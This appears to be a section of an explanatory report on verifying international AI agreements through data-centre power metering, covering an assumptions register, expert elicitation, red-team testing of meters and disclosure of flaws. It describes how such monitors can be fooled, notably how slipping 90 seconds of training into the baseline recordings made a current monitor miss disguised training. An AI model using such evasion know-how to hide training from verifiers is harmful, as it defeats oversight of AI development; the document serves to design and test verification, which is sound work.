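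| Nobody can alter the meter or sensors without leaving a trace. | Every later reading is unreliable. | Tamper-evidence specialists who didn't design the equipment | Have them attack identical copies in a laboratory. |
| The declared work ran and needed the energy claimed. | Hidden work takes its place. | Engineers who optimise AI software | Rerun random samples on trusted hardware at a known clock speed. |
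| The recordings used to define normal work contain no hidden training. | The verifier's software learns to ignore training. | Signal-processing specialists | Run known training, both open and disguised, and check for alarms. |
| The readings reveal only what the parties agreed. | The prover loses secrets. | Side-channel specialists chosen by the prover | Ask them to reconstruct the site's work from the readings. |

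Analysts should prioritise assumptions that could fail without anyone noticing. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which raise alarms about honest work, from silent ones, which let hidden training pass. His monitor compares a chip's current with recordings of permitted work. When he left idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so a verifier would quickly have noticed the mistake.

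He caused the silent failure by adding just 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm's threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in one test where training and permitted work shared the chip. A check with undisguised training wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of that training. The test in the register therefore includes disguised training.

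### Question the specialists separately

Each specialist will notice different things. A metering engineer knows how sensors drift and how people have cheated electricity companies. An electrical engineer can find supply routes that are missing from the drawing. A tamper-evidence specialist can judge the seals, and someone who has run a data centre knows how often technicians need to open the equipment for ordinary repairs.

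The experts should answer in writing before they talk to one another. In the 1950s RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of confident or senior people. But in a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates brought the group closer to agreement without making it more accurate. The organisers should therefore keep the first answers and share the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

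In its work on model-weight theft, RAND showed experts draft scores, which may have pulled their estimates towards the draft. Collecting the experts' independent estimates before showing them the draft would avoid that problem.

A poor question would be "Is the meter secure against tampering?" It doesn't say who the attacker is, and a polite expert may simply agree. A better version would be:

"A state keeps this meter in its own building and has six months between inspections. It wants the readings to be 30% too low for three of those months. How likely is it that two inspectors with a day on site would find no sign of this? Give your best estimate and a range you are 90% sure contains the true figure. Which of our assumptions do you think are wrong?"

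The 30% comes from the violation, because 400 extra servers would raise the real draw to 14 MW and the meter would have to read about 30% low to keep showing 10 MW. The last part of the question makes it easy for the expert to reject its premises, for example by explaining that the prover would never need to touch the meter.

Combining the answers takes care. Suppose five experts put the chance of undetected tampering at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The average is about 20% and the median is 5%, but neither is much use until someone asks the fifth expert why their estimate is so high. That expert may have misunderstood the question, or may know of an attack the others have never seen.

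Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 such studies in 2017 and found that this usually worked better than weighting everyone equally. This is harder for attacks by states, because there are few known answers to test people on. A narrow range of estimates from a small panel should also not be very reassuring, given how much RAND's experts disagreed about such attacks.

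### Test the plan on paper, then attack the equipment

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest an exercise for future research. A red team thinks of ways to hide a forbidden training run or data centre, a blue team works out how verification could catch it, and the red team then looks for ways around those methods. One evasion they list is putting a data centre inside a power plant. For the example site, the blue team might respond by moving the sensors to the server halls, and the red team might then look for cables that reach the halls by another route. The exercise takes only a few days, so the parties can do it before they buy any equipment, but it can't show whether a seal or sensor would survive a real attack.

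The verifier should buy extra meters and give them to a team at a laboratory that had no part in the design, which would test them by attacking them. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend that people who test AI systems adopt the formal rules of engagement used in cybersecurity. For the meter, these rules would specify which equipment the team may attack, how long it has, what it knows at the start and who receives the results. The team should have the full design, since the prover would have it too.

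The parties could also test the sensors, the software and the verifier's judgement together in a blind trial. On days chosen at random, the operator would run up to 400 servers on undeclared work, and the verifier would have to say when this had happened and how many servers were involved.

A paid or public challenge would bring in people the organisers don't know, but its results are easy to overstate. If 20 teams try to defeat the meter and all fail, the organisers can be 95% confident that a similar team would succeed less than about 14% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). They would learn little about how a state with more money and several years would do.

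### Handle the findings and keep the model current

In cybersecurity, researchers usually report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and allow time for a repair before they publish it. Sinha and colleagues call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Between rival states, telling only the manufacturer could give its home state an advantage, so the agreement should require testers to tell both parties at the same time. The parties could keep a public register of which assumptions have failed and what they are doing about it, with the technical details in a confidential annex.

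Some flaws cannot be fixed. For these, Sinha and colleagues advise allowing more time before disclosure, involving more of the people affected, and adding other layers of protection. The verifier would also have to use other evidence to check any readings taken since the flaw became exploitable.

The parties should review the model at least once a year, and whenever someone publishes a relevant attack, the site changes its equipment or an alarm remains unexplained. New research can also make an entry out of date. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring wrongly detects training. By the end of November, researchers had published such figures for single chips and simulated data centres, but not for real data centres.

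The first decision in this example, to accept a 1% error, will eventually change as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, 100 kW would support about ten times as much computing after five years (1.6⁵ = 10.5), and the forbidden run that now takes ten servers almost ten years would take less than a year.
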